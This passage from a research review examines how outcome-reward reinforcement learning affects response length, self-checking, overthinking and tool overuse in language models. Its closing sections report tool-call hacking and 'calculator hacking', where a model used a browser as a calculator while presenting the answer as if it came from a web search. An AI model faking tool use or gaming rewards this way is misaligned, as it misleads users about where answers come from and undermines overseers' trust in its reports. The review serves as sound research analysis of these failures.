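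Longer responses often accompany higher scores. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a run's average response length correlated with its accuracy at 0.87 over ten runs with one model and 0.97 over six runs with another. But these runs used different training methods, and the method with the best scores also produced the longest responses. The researchers acknowledge that longer reasoning could have raised accuracy, better training could have lengthened reasoning, or a single change in the model could have caused both.

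Xin, Liu and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they added a length reward to their format reward. It added about four to five points of accuracy for three of their six models and less for the others, so encouraging a certain length can help some models even when nothing rewards correctness. But the reward also discouraged overlong responses, and the experiment didn't hold reasoning fixed, so the training may also have changed how the models reasoned.

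Other results show that accuracy can improve without longer responses. Liu, Yin and colleagues' vision model averaged 39.2% on six visual reasoning tests before reinforcement learning. It scored 44.0% after GRPO, which lengthened its responses, and 43.6% after GSPO, which shortened them. When Samineni and colleagues trained their 1.5B model only on correct responses, its accuracy on Countdown rose from almost zero to 53.6% with hardly any change in length. Training with GRPO raised accuracy to 71.4%, but GRPO also uses incorrect responses, so the extra 18 points may not have come from longer responses.

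Length alone therefore mostly doesn't increase reward. Extra tokens may help when a problem takes more steps to solve, but many of them appear in wrong answers, which receive no reward. Part of the growth happens because the algorithm penalizes length too little, rather than because the model is learning a skill that increases reward.

Longer responses don't reliably appear early in training either. Models usually learn a new answer format within tens of steps, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened throughout its training. In the GRPO run by Liu and colleagues, responses kept growing after reward improvement slowed, and on Countdown wrong answers got shorter before they got longer. If anything, the growth that looks most like an artifact comes late.

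Length alone does not lower an outcome reward until a response nears or reaches the length limit. A correct answer earns 1 whether it takes 200 tokens or 2,000, but a response that hits the limit before giving an answer earns 0. Some teams, including Liu, Yin and colleagues, also subtract a penalty as a response approaches the limit.

People who take a longer response as a sign of deeper thought can miss a model's weak judgment. Length doesn't inflate the score as a change of format can, because a wrong answer is wrong at any length. The exception is a test with a tight token limit. For example, someone who saw only the scores of Mu and colleagues' 7B model under an 8,192-token limit would probably conclude that it had become much better at mathematics.

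There is little evidence that growth in length delays better judgment. If it did, removing the length bias should have raised accuracy, but when Mu and colleagues removed it, accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. A collapse in length may be more harmful, because once a model stops writing out its reasoning, as the one trained on audio questions did, training has almost no reasoning to strengthen.

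## Repeated self-checking and overthinking

Some of a long response goes back over work the model has already done. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that 17% to 48% of a model's tokens came after it first stated an answer. Token counts don't show whether this extra text made the answers more reliable.

A reader can recognize a self-check from its wording, but to identify overthinking, the reader has to judge whether the extra work could still improve the answer. Here is an invented response to the island problem.

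| Passage | Tokens so far |
|---|---|
| "Each arrangement has probability 64/78125 and there are 35 of them, so the answer is 448/15625." | 80 |
| "Wait, let me check the 35. 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 / 24 = 35. Yes." | 110 |
| "Let me double-check the product. 35 × 64 = 2240, and 2240/78125 = 448/15625." | 145 |
| "However, I should verify this another way. Choosing the three islands without treasure also gives 35." | 185 |
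| The boxed answer, 448/15625 | 200 |

The answer appears after 80 tokens, and the model then checks it three times. These checks are also overthinking, because the answer was already right. If the model had left out the factor of 35 and first written 64/78125, a check that caught the error would not have been overthinking. A model can also overthink without checking anything, for example by going on to derive a formula for any number of islands.

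### Where self-checks come from

*DeepSeek-R1* drew attention to self-checks by describing an "aha moment" in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. An intermediate version of the model was looking for the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers use "aha moment" to refer to a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait", which they see as a distinct change in how it reasoned.

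They also counted ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400. At step 8,200 they doubled the token limit, and both response length and accuracy jumped, so the late spike may partly reflect the higher limit.

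Longer responses also contain more of most words. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's correct answers to a set of mathematics questions were about eight times as long as its base model's. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per response, those words may not have become a larger share of the model's text over training.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model also checked itself before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 mathematics questions and found a fair number of self-checks, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Reinforcement learning made this behavior more frequent.

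*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed history of the word "wait". It examines 18 training runs in which reinforcement learning started directly from a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. The table shows some of those runs and two that started from base models that already used the word.

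| Model after reinforcement learning | MATH-500 before (%) | MATH-500 after (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 10.8 | 91.4 | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9 | 76.0 | below 0.01 | 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | 71.2 | 79.0 | below 0.01 | 0.29 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 65.8 | 76.4 | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero | 52.3 | 84.9 | 5.07 | 12.68 |

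The word became noticeably more common in only one of the 18 runs, General-Reasoner. Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its base model scored poorly partly because of the prompt template, but the trained model still solved nine problems in ten while hardly using the word.

Models usually pick up "wait" from training data. OLMo-3 wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pretraining and 4.03 times after a later stage whose data included long reasoning examples. Of 14 models that didn't use the word at first, 13 began to use it after being trained to imitate such examples.

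Reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen a model's habit of self-checking. Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO, without a drift penalty, on the same OLMo-3 base model. After 400 steps, the rate of self-checking was 19% below the base model's, whereas the developers' run had raised it by 58% at the same step.

In another experiment, a small Qwen model learned from 512 examples to begin sentences with "Wait". It then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Almost half of its responses had initially hit the token limit and earned no reward, which could have discouraged checking. But the word also disappeared with the limit raised to 8,192 tokens. GRPO would have this effect if the word was more common in the model's wrong responses than in its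 right ones.

Counting the word "wait" doesn't reliably measure self-checking. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), "wait" made up about 97% of the keyword matches in DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Liu and colleagues left it off their own list because it produced too many false positives. Even "check again" can mislead, since a model trying values one by one may use the phrase when it moves to the next value. Kou and colleagues found that similar openings, such as "hmm" and "let me check", didn't replace "wait" in the runs without it, but a model can also check a step without announcing it.

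These differences in counting probably explain some conflicting reports. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in training and a gradual increase later. It counted responses that contained at least one word from a list that included "but" and "maybe", so longer responses were more likely to be counted. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for shifts in reasoning strategy in over a million responses from hundreds of training checkpoints. Such shifts were rare and didn't become more frequent with training.

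Models can quickly learn the style of self-checking by imitation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained small Qwen models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. After only 8,000 examples, the share of responses with self-checks rose from under 5% to about 75%. The models' accuracy fell at the same time, and some never recovered even with 220,000 examples. In this case, the surface behavior appeared before the skill it resembles because of imitation, not an outcome reward.

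### What later checks do to the answer

To measure how checks affect the answer, Kang and colleagues had a language model read each response line by line and list every line that stated a possible final answer. The model only had to recognize what the problem asked for, not solve it. People reviewed 426 of the listed answers and judged that 94% were correctly identified. Kang and colleagues then compared each answer with the one before it. Over 90% of the passages between answers left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

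Final accuracy then splits into two parts:

final accuracy = first-answer accuracy + (c − s)

Here c is the share of responses in which the first answer is wrong and the final answer is right, and s is the share in which the first answer is right and the final answer is wrong. Everything written after the first answer added only 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model.

Kang and colleagues used the same split to see where the gains from reinforcement learning come from. In a 7B model, training raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1. In a 32B model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Better first answers therefore account for about 99% of the improvement in the smaller model and 94% in the larger one.

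Both models had learned to imitate long reasoning before this training, so they already checked themselves often. The split might look different for a model that starts with few self-checks. The split also misses checks that come before the first answer, because if a model corrects a mistake partway through its derivation, the correction counts towards first-answer accuracy.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label steps throughout the responses of four reasoning models and found that often a third or more were reflective. They separated rethinking, where the model changes its approach, from rechecking, where it verifies an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of the reflective steps, and 85% to 95% of these rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

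The remaining 5% to 15% could still matter, because one response may contain many rechecks. If each has a 10% chance of catching an error, independently of the others, ten have a 65% chance of catching at least one. Real checks aren't independent, since a model that repeats a calculation tends to repeat its mistake. Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks of a kind that had rarely found errors before, which cut token use by up to 20% without lowering accuracy.

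Checks made after a model has given its answer seem less effective. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined what the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did after answering. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

A model may settle on its answer well before it stops reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured the model's probability for its final answer after each step of a response. This probability often jumped in a single step and then stayed the same while the model kept writing.

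Outcome training doesn't reliably make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at every token and measured how far its answer probabilities differed from those with the full reasoning. After training with an outcome reward, the reasoning affected the answer less on 19 of 40 puzzle-like tasks. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect, a model that learned to answer directly did about as well as one that reasoned first. The effect reliably grew on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

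### Longer responses to problems already solved

Self-checking is mainly a problem when it grows where a model no longer makes mistakes. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined problems that a model already solved in every rollout before reinforcement learning. The model's responses to these problems still got longer during GRPO training, in both the training and test sets.

The rewards on these problems can't have caused the growth directly. A group in which every rollout is correct gives no training signal, so it doesn't make "wait" or anything else more or less likely. The training also had no drift penalty that could have changed the model on its own. If the model later got one of these problems wrong, that group could produce a signal, but as long as the model kept solving them, the change had to come from training on other problems.

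Wu and colleagues describe this as spillover. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that makes it more likely to write "wait" on a hard problem can do the same on an easy one. Each "wait" tends to start another stretch of reasoning. In their run, words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on problems the model always solved, and increased even more on those it solved less than 60% of the time.

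A uniform change in how often a model checks itself can produce a larger increase on hard problems, so a larger increase there does not necessarily mean that the model was learning when to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes "wait" after 1% of steps on easy problems and 5% on hard ones. If training multiplies the odds of the word by e everywhere, the rates become about 2.7% and 12.5%. The rate rises more on hard problems, although the model has learned nothing new about which problems need checking.

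The evidence for spillover is fairly strong, because responses to a problem without a training signal can only change through training on other problems. It's less clear why responses to the hard problems got longer. Checks may have helped on those problems, but Wu and colleagues also used the version of GRPO that favors long wrong answers, and that bias could spill over in the same way.

### When further reasoning lowers accuracy

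More reasoning can also do harm, since a model may abandon a right answer. If p is the chance that the current answer is right, f the chance that more work fixes a wrong answer and s the chance that it spoils a right one, the expected change in accuracy is

(1 − p)f − ps

If continuing corrects 10% of wrong answers (f) and spoils 1% of right ones (s), it raises accuracy by 4.5 percentage points when the model is right half the time. It lowers accuracy by about 0.7 points when the model is right 97% of the time.

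*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked such answer changes in a 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 41.4% with a budget of 2,000 tokens to 55.6% with 10,000, then fell to 53.1% with 16,000. For every change from wrong to right, there were 0.28 changes from right to wrong at 2,000 tokens and 2.84 at 16,000. The 2.5-point decline, about five of the test's 198 questions, is small compared with the 14-point gain before it.

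Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured six open models from 2025 in more detail. They cut each response into steps of about 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from the end of each step. They then found the earliest point k* with the highest accuracy. If L(k) is the number of reasoning tokens up to point k, P(k) the accuracy there and n the end of the reasoning, their two measures are

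overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)

accuracy lost = P(k*) − P(n)

On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after the best point, and accuracy was 9.0 points lower at the end than at that point.

| Test | Reasoning after the best point (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 57.2 | 4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 59.9 | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 61.4 | 17.0 |

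On MATH-500, the extra reasoning was mostly wasted but lowered accuracy only slightly. On the science questions, less of the reasoning came after the best stopping point, but accuracy fell much more. The overthinking ratio was 41% for GPT-OSS-20B and 74% for the largest Qwen3 model tested, so overthinking at the higher rate isn't inevitable for a model that reasons at length.

Part of the measured loss is probably an artifact of choosing the best point after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at every point in a response. With 16 samples at each of 32 points, the highest accuracy at any point will be about 75% by luck, so the measured loss will be about 25 points even though the model's chance of answering correctly never changed. This error is large when the model is unsure and disappears when it always gives the same answer, which may explain some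 of the contrast between the science questions and MATH-500.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches a right answer but ends with a wrong one, from overthinking that only adds length. They mostly tested models that handle images as well as text. Harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form questions. Their method identifies these cases in hindsight, and some of the early right answers may be lucky guesses. But guessing should succeed more often on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't explain why the free-form rate is higher.

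At least one recent model checks itself less often per token than older ones. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B wrote "wait" 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 2.8 to 3.9 times for three models from the earlier Qwen3 family. Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.4% on the benchmark. It may still write many checks in total if its responses are longer, and its developers haven't released the base model that would show where the habit came from.

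### Whether checks pay off on hard problems

Advocates of long reasoning can reply that even if most checks only confirm an answer, a small chance of catching an error may justify many of them, since there is no way to know in advance which answers are wrong. Kang and colleagues' own results support this. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer reduced token use by 30% but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average. The loss was largest, at 5.8 points, on the difficult AIME 2025 competition.

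Even on the easier MATH-500, stopping early lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the number of errors. The small model that decided when to stop may have caused some of these errors, since it could mistake an intermediate result for an answer. But always stopping at the first answer clearly reduces accuracy. The best stopping point, which Guan and colleagues found in hindsight, differs between responses, and a model can't find it the same way because it doesn't have the correct answer.

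The role of the extra reasoning text seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to read the final answer from a model's internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the classifier could read the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the reasoning based on the classifier's predictions saved up to 80% of the tokens on those questions but only 30% on the harder GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Backtracking occurred almost exclusively in responses where the classifier's predictions shifted a lot. It therefore seems to reflect real uncertainty, even if it doesn't always lead to a better answer.

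Better-targeted checks may help more. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that spontaneous changes of approach seldom improved accuracy, but that prompting a model to reconsider when it was very uncertain reliably did. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer and asked it to explain what had gone wrong and change its strategy. It then solved 43 of them. They tested only answers they knew to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same request would make a model abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

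Current models don't match their checking to problem difficulty very well. All four models that Long and colleagues tested had their highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, the easiest of the sets compared, which also included AIME. Kang and colleagues also found more reflection after the first answer on easier problems. Checking may well help on hard problems, but models do much of it on easier ones, where little improvement is possible.

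### Self-checks compared with fast reactions

Self-checks generally don't appear early in outcome training. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, "wait" became common only in the last quarter of the run, long after accuracy on easier mathematics problems had reached 90% to 95%. In most of the runs that Kou and colleagues studied, the word never became common. When a model checks itself from the first step, it has usually learned the habit from its training data.

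Self-checks also earn little reward by themselves. A check earns reward only if it finds an error that the model can then fix, which already requires some judgment. A model that checks a poor solution with the same poor method usually just confirms it. Reflection after the first answer adds a few points to a finished model's score, but it accounted for almost none of the improvement during the two training runs that Kang and colleagues examined.

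An outcome reward penalizes overthinking when a check replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but not when the check only confirms a right answer and the response stays within the token limit. Groups of all-correct rollouts produce no signal, so training has no direct way to remove needless checks from problems the model always solves.

People can mistake frequent self-checks for care and overlook poor judgment, as they can with long responses, though the self-checks don't inflate the score. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 36 times in one solution, including once to note that 2 equals 2/1.

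The best evidence, from the same model, suggests that the habit does not delay judgment about when to check. Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the word followed 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. False alarms increased much less than error detection did, so the model was learning when to check while also learning to check more often.

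## Unnecessary tool calls

A model that can call tools can also use them to recheck finished work. For example, after working out the island answer, 448/15625, it might send 35 × 64 / 78125 to a Python interpreter, get the same number back, and box its original answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) classifies such a call as redundant, because the model could solve the problem without the tool. Tool overuse also includes irrelevant calls, where the tool can't help with the problem at all, such as consulting a weather service about the islands.

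Zeng and colleagues measured irrelevant calls with a test that offers a model only unsuitable tools. Leading commercial models made a call anyway about 20% of the time, and open models 37.5% of the time. Redundant calls are harder to count, because the researcher has to know what the model can do without tools. Zeng and colleagues had each model attempt each GSM8K problem eight times without tools, and classed a problem as simple for that model if at least half of the attempts were right. When they offered a Python interpreter, the models averaged about 0.9 calls per simple problem.

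### Why an outcome reward favors extra calls

Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 90% of problems without a tool. Calling the tool would turn a wrong answer into a right one on 4% of problems, and a right answer into a wrong one on 1%, for example because the model misreads the output. Calling the tool on every problem would therefore raise accuracy to 93%, so a reward based only on correct answers gives the model an incentive to do so.

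| When the model calls the tool | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 |
| On every problem | 0.93 |
| Only where the call corrects a wrong answer | 0.94 |

A model that calls the tool every time earns three points more than one that never calls it, although 95% of the calls change nothing. A model that called the tool only when necessary would earn just one point more than the model that always calls it. If calls never did any harm, these two models would do equally well.

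Zeng and colleagues express the same idea as a condition. Calling the tool is the better choice if

P_tool − P_alone > (λ/R) × (k_tool − k_alone)

where P_tool and P_alone are the chances of a correct answer with and without the tool, R is the reward for a correct answer, k is the effort each option takes and λ is the price the reward puts on effort. A pure outcome reward sets λ to zero, so even an improvement of one in 10,000 justifies a call, whereas a reward that charges for calls raises the threshold.

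This condition identifies the best policy but doesn't say how quickly training moves towards it. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive the speed for an idealized form of outcome training on a single question. If I is the share of rollouts that call a tool, C the accuracy of those rollouts, D the accuracy of the others and A the overall accuracy, then

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

dA/dt = A(1 − A)

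where t is training time. Tool calls become more common only if rollouts with calls succeed more often than rollouts without them.

The equations also imply that a slight gain in accuracy has little effect on how often the model calls the tool. The odds of a tool call grow at the rate C − D, which is 0.03 if the tool raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, while the odds of a correct answer grow at a rate of 1. Once nearly every rollout is correct, training has almost no signal to favor the calls. According to the equations, training eventually multiplies the odds of a call by the starting value of C/D. A model that starts by calling the tool in half of its rollouts would end at 51% with the accuracies above, and at 80% on a hard problem with C = 0.4 and D = 0.1.

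On this account, the large increases should come on problems where tools help, which isn't overuse. Overuse would arise if the habit carried over to easier problems, as Wu and colleagues found for the word "wait". The equations leave this out because they treat every question separately.

### How call counts change during training

Zeng and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The models first imitated examples of tool use, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. During reinforcement learning, the 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with a maximum of 16. The 3B model's count rose especially fast.

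To judge how many calls were reasonable, they sampled each model 1,024 times per problem before reinforcement learning. They used the correct attempts to estimate the most calls the model needed for each problem, then averaged these estimates over problems. After reinforcement learning, the models consistently exceeded this upper bound. But the bound may be too low for a trained model, because it can solve harder problems than before, which may take more calls.

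The final scores show that calls and accuracy often rose together.

| Model and test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 60.7 | 92.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10.4 | 40.0 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 2.9 | 23.3 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| 32B, GSM8K | 91.4 | 94.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 56.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 54.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

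(The "before" models had not yet imitated the examples of tool use, so the changes come from both stages.)

On the competition problems, the extra calls accompanied large gains, and many of them may have been useful. On the grade-school problems, which are a better test for overuse, the 7B model called the interpreter more often, while the 32B model halved its calls and became slightly more accurate. ReTool-32B, trained with the recipe Zeng and colleagues followed, made 2.5 calls per problem on the same test, so the recipe and model size alone don't determine how often a model calls the interpreter.

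There is better evidence that the 7B model made unnecessary calls. When Zeng and colleagues continued its training with a small penalty for each call, its average over the three tests fell from 5.1 calls to 1.7, and its accuracy fell by only about one point.

Hu, Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on what makes the number of tool calls rise or fall. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, one tool to zoom in on part of an image and another to run Python. They trained three versions of the model to imitate different sets of examples. Each example that used a tool contained one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on the same questions, with a reward only for correct answers.

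| Calls per example imitated | Responses with a call, before RL (%) | Responses with a call, after RL (%) | Accuracy with tools, after RL (%) | Accuracy without tools, after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7 | 75.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| Two or three | 58.5 | 20.8 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| Four or more | 50.6 | 5.4 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

The more calls the examples had contained, the more completely the model stopped using tools. Before reinforcement learning, access to the tools lowered the second version's accuracy by 14.7 points and the third's by 20.1. Rollouts with calls presumably failed more often than those without, and if so, the equation for dI/dt predicts the decline in tool use. Hu, Lee and colleagues suspect that these versions called tools without enough reasoning, because the examples with many calls averaged 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the examples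 with a single call.

The version that had imitated single calls is the clearest case of tool overuse under a pure outcome reward. By the end of training, it called a tool in three quarters of its responses, yet it was equally accurate when the researchers took the tools away. Some calls may have helped and others hurt by the same amount, but training slightly increased tool use even though it did not improve accuracy on average.

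Tool use can also almost disappear while a model improves. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) took a model that could already zoom in on images and trained it on questions about where objects are in three-dimensional space. The share of rollouts with a zoom fell from about 20% early in training to about 2% by step 80, while accuracy on a separate test rose to 59.2%. The researchers had removed two likely causes of the decline, division by response length and the penalty for running out of turns. Outcome training therefore has no general tendency to add tool calls. Whether calls increase or decrease depends on the task and on what the model learned beforehand.

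### Accuracy lost on easy problems

Redundant tool calls can lower accuracy as well as waste resources. Zeng and colleagues found that offering a tool usually made models less accurate on easy problems. On simple GSM8K problems, the average loss was 6.8 points for six commercial or very large models, 14.5 points for six smaller open models, and 3.3 points for four models that had learned tool use through reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 fell from 98.0% to 86.5%. The researchers think that the calls fill the model's context with uninformative material that disturbs its reasoning.

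The calls can't easily explain all of these losses. GLM-4.6 lost 5.0 points while making only 0.09 calls per problem. Even if each call went to a different problem, more than half of the responses with a call would have had to change from right to wrong to account for the loss. The instructions for using the tool, or the different response format, may have lowered the score even when the model made no calls. Zeng and colleagues also selected the simple problems by the models' scores without tools, which favors problems on which a model happened to do well without them.

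The same comparison is weak evidence that reinforcement learning causes overuse. The four RL-trained models averaged 1.42 calls per simple problem, 65% more than the six smaller open models, but the two groups differ in size, model family and earlier training. The gap also comes almost entirely from ReTool-32B, which averaged 3.09 calls. The other three RL-trained models averaged 0.87, close to the open models' 0.86.

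The tool helped one of the RL-trained models, SimpleTIR-7B, raising its accuracy on simple problems from 89.9% to 96.9% with 1.2 calls per problem. Its developers had excluded from training any rollout with a turn that accomplished nothing. Many of the model's calls were still redundant, because simple problems are defined as ones it can usually solve alone. But the calls corrected enough of its occasional mistakes that an outcome reward would still favor making them.

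### Calls that a run could do without

Long research tasks give a model many more chances to make unnecessary calls than mathematics problems do. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks may require searching the web, reading files and running code. A language model judged each run step by step and marked the calls that could be deleted, or merged with a neighboring call, without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

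The judge marked 68.0% of all calls as removable, and 82.8% of the runs contained at least one, with an average of 5.7 in those runs. On average, then, a run made about seven calls and needed about two. The share of runs with a removable call was similar for the two models, at 85.7% for the 9B model and 80.2% for the 27B model.

Most of the unnecessary calls were ones that returned nothing new, such as aimless searches or rechecks of facts the model had already confirmed. These were the least harmful. Calls that nearly duplicated an earlier request and result were more strongly associated with wrong answers, partly because a model could get stuck repeating them until it reached the call limit. Ye and colleagues found a similar association when a model ignored a useful clue and searched elsewhere.

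The 68% figure relies on hindsight, as do the best stopping points in the studies of overthinking. A search that finds nothing can be removed once the run is over, but it may have been sensible to try. The figure measures how much shorter a run could have been, and poor judgment accounts for only part of that difference.

Ye and colleagues also argue that models call tools too often even before agent training, and that later training adds to the bias. They cite other papers for this because their runs use finished Qwen3.5 models, with no earlier versions for comparison.

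*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of unnecessary tool calls in general-purpose models. It tested them on tasks of controlled difficulty, the easiest of which asked for things like the capital of France or the product of 235 and 48. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. The models had no special training for the test, but they aren't base models, and their developers may have included tool use in their training. The result therefore shows that models can overuse tools without specialized agent training, but not that they do so before any reinforcement learning.

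Models seem to make unnecessary tool calls despite having much of the information needed to recognize when they can do without a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would fail without a tool, using the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. Across six models the classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 (0.5 is chance), and it also worked within each level of difficulty. Telling the models to call tools sparingly reduced necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones for each call saved per task.

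### Calls made for show

An excess tool call differs from a decorative one, which is made only for show. If a model uses the interpreter to confirm 448/15625 and would change its answer on seeing a different number, the call is excess but still serves as a check. If the model would box 448/15625 whatever the interpreter returned, the call is decorative. Researchers can detect an excess call by removing it and seeing whether the answer stays right. To detect a decorative call, they have to change the tool's output and see whether the answer changes.

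In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe decorative calls in research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and other document collections. They call it tool-call hacking when a model earns a high reward while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They expect this mainly with search tools, because a model can ignore a retrieved document and answer from memory, whereas a wrong calculator result is usually visible in the answer.

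The usual reward for such agents is

R = λ R_format + (1 − λ) R_answer

where R_format is for well-formed tags and tool calls, R_answer is for a correct final answer, and λ sets the balance, so a correctly written call can earn credit by itself. The final answer doesn't reveal whether the model used the documents, so nothing in the reward favors reading them over guessing correctly.

Ma and colleagues also count it as tool-call hacking when a model comes to rely on very few tools. They measure the spread of calls over K tools with

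H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log K

where p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i. H is 1 if the model uses all the tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. In an existing agent called DeepResearcher, H fell during training. That alone is ambiguous, because a model that has found the most useful tool would show the same decline. The test that changes the retrieved documents is better evidence of hacking, since an honest use of any tool should be sensitive to its results.

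Rewarding the calls themselves makes the problem worse. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model made many redundant calls when any tool call earned reward, while a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per problem. A model trained first with a more careful reward for tool use kept making three to five calls per problem in a second stage that neither rewarded nor penalized tool calls.

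Even a bonus that requires a correct answer doesn't reliably teach a model to choose better calls. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for responses that both called a zoom tool and answered correctly. The bonus increased both the gains from calls that corrected mistakes and the losses from calls that made right answers wrong. When Kim and colleagues added a similar bonus, their model used the tool constantly and became only slightly more accurate. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a model rewarded for calls that appeared relevant to the goal earned more and more of that reward late in training, while its reward for correct answers collapsed.

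In a related case, OpenAI's widely used GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) calls this "calculator hacking" and describes it as a new form of reward hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviors, under the heading "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

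The behavior was rare but persisted in later models. In samples of ChatGPT conversations, an automated grader found it in about 11 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues had predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 by having it continue earlier conversations, which was about 21 times too low. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

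The sum in such a response may well be right, but it is deceptive to present it as the result of a search. A reward that depends only on the final answer gives no extra credit for opening a browser, so it has no obvious way of reinforcing a fake search. If the behavior is reward hacking, as Williams and colleagues believe, some part of the training probably rewarded the appearance of web use, but they don't identify which part. The case is therefore better evidence of a faulty reward than of the effects of a pure outcome reward.

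### Whether calls increase before accuracy

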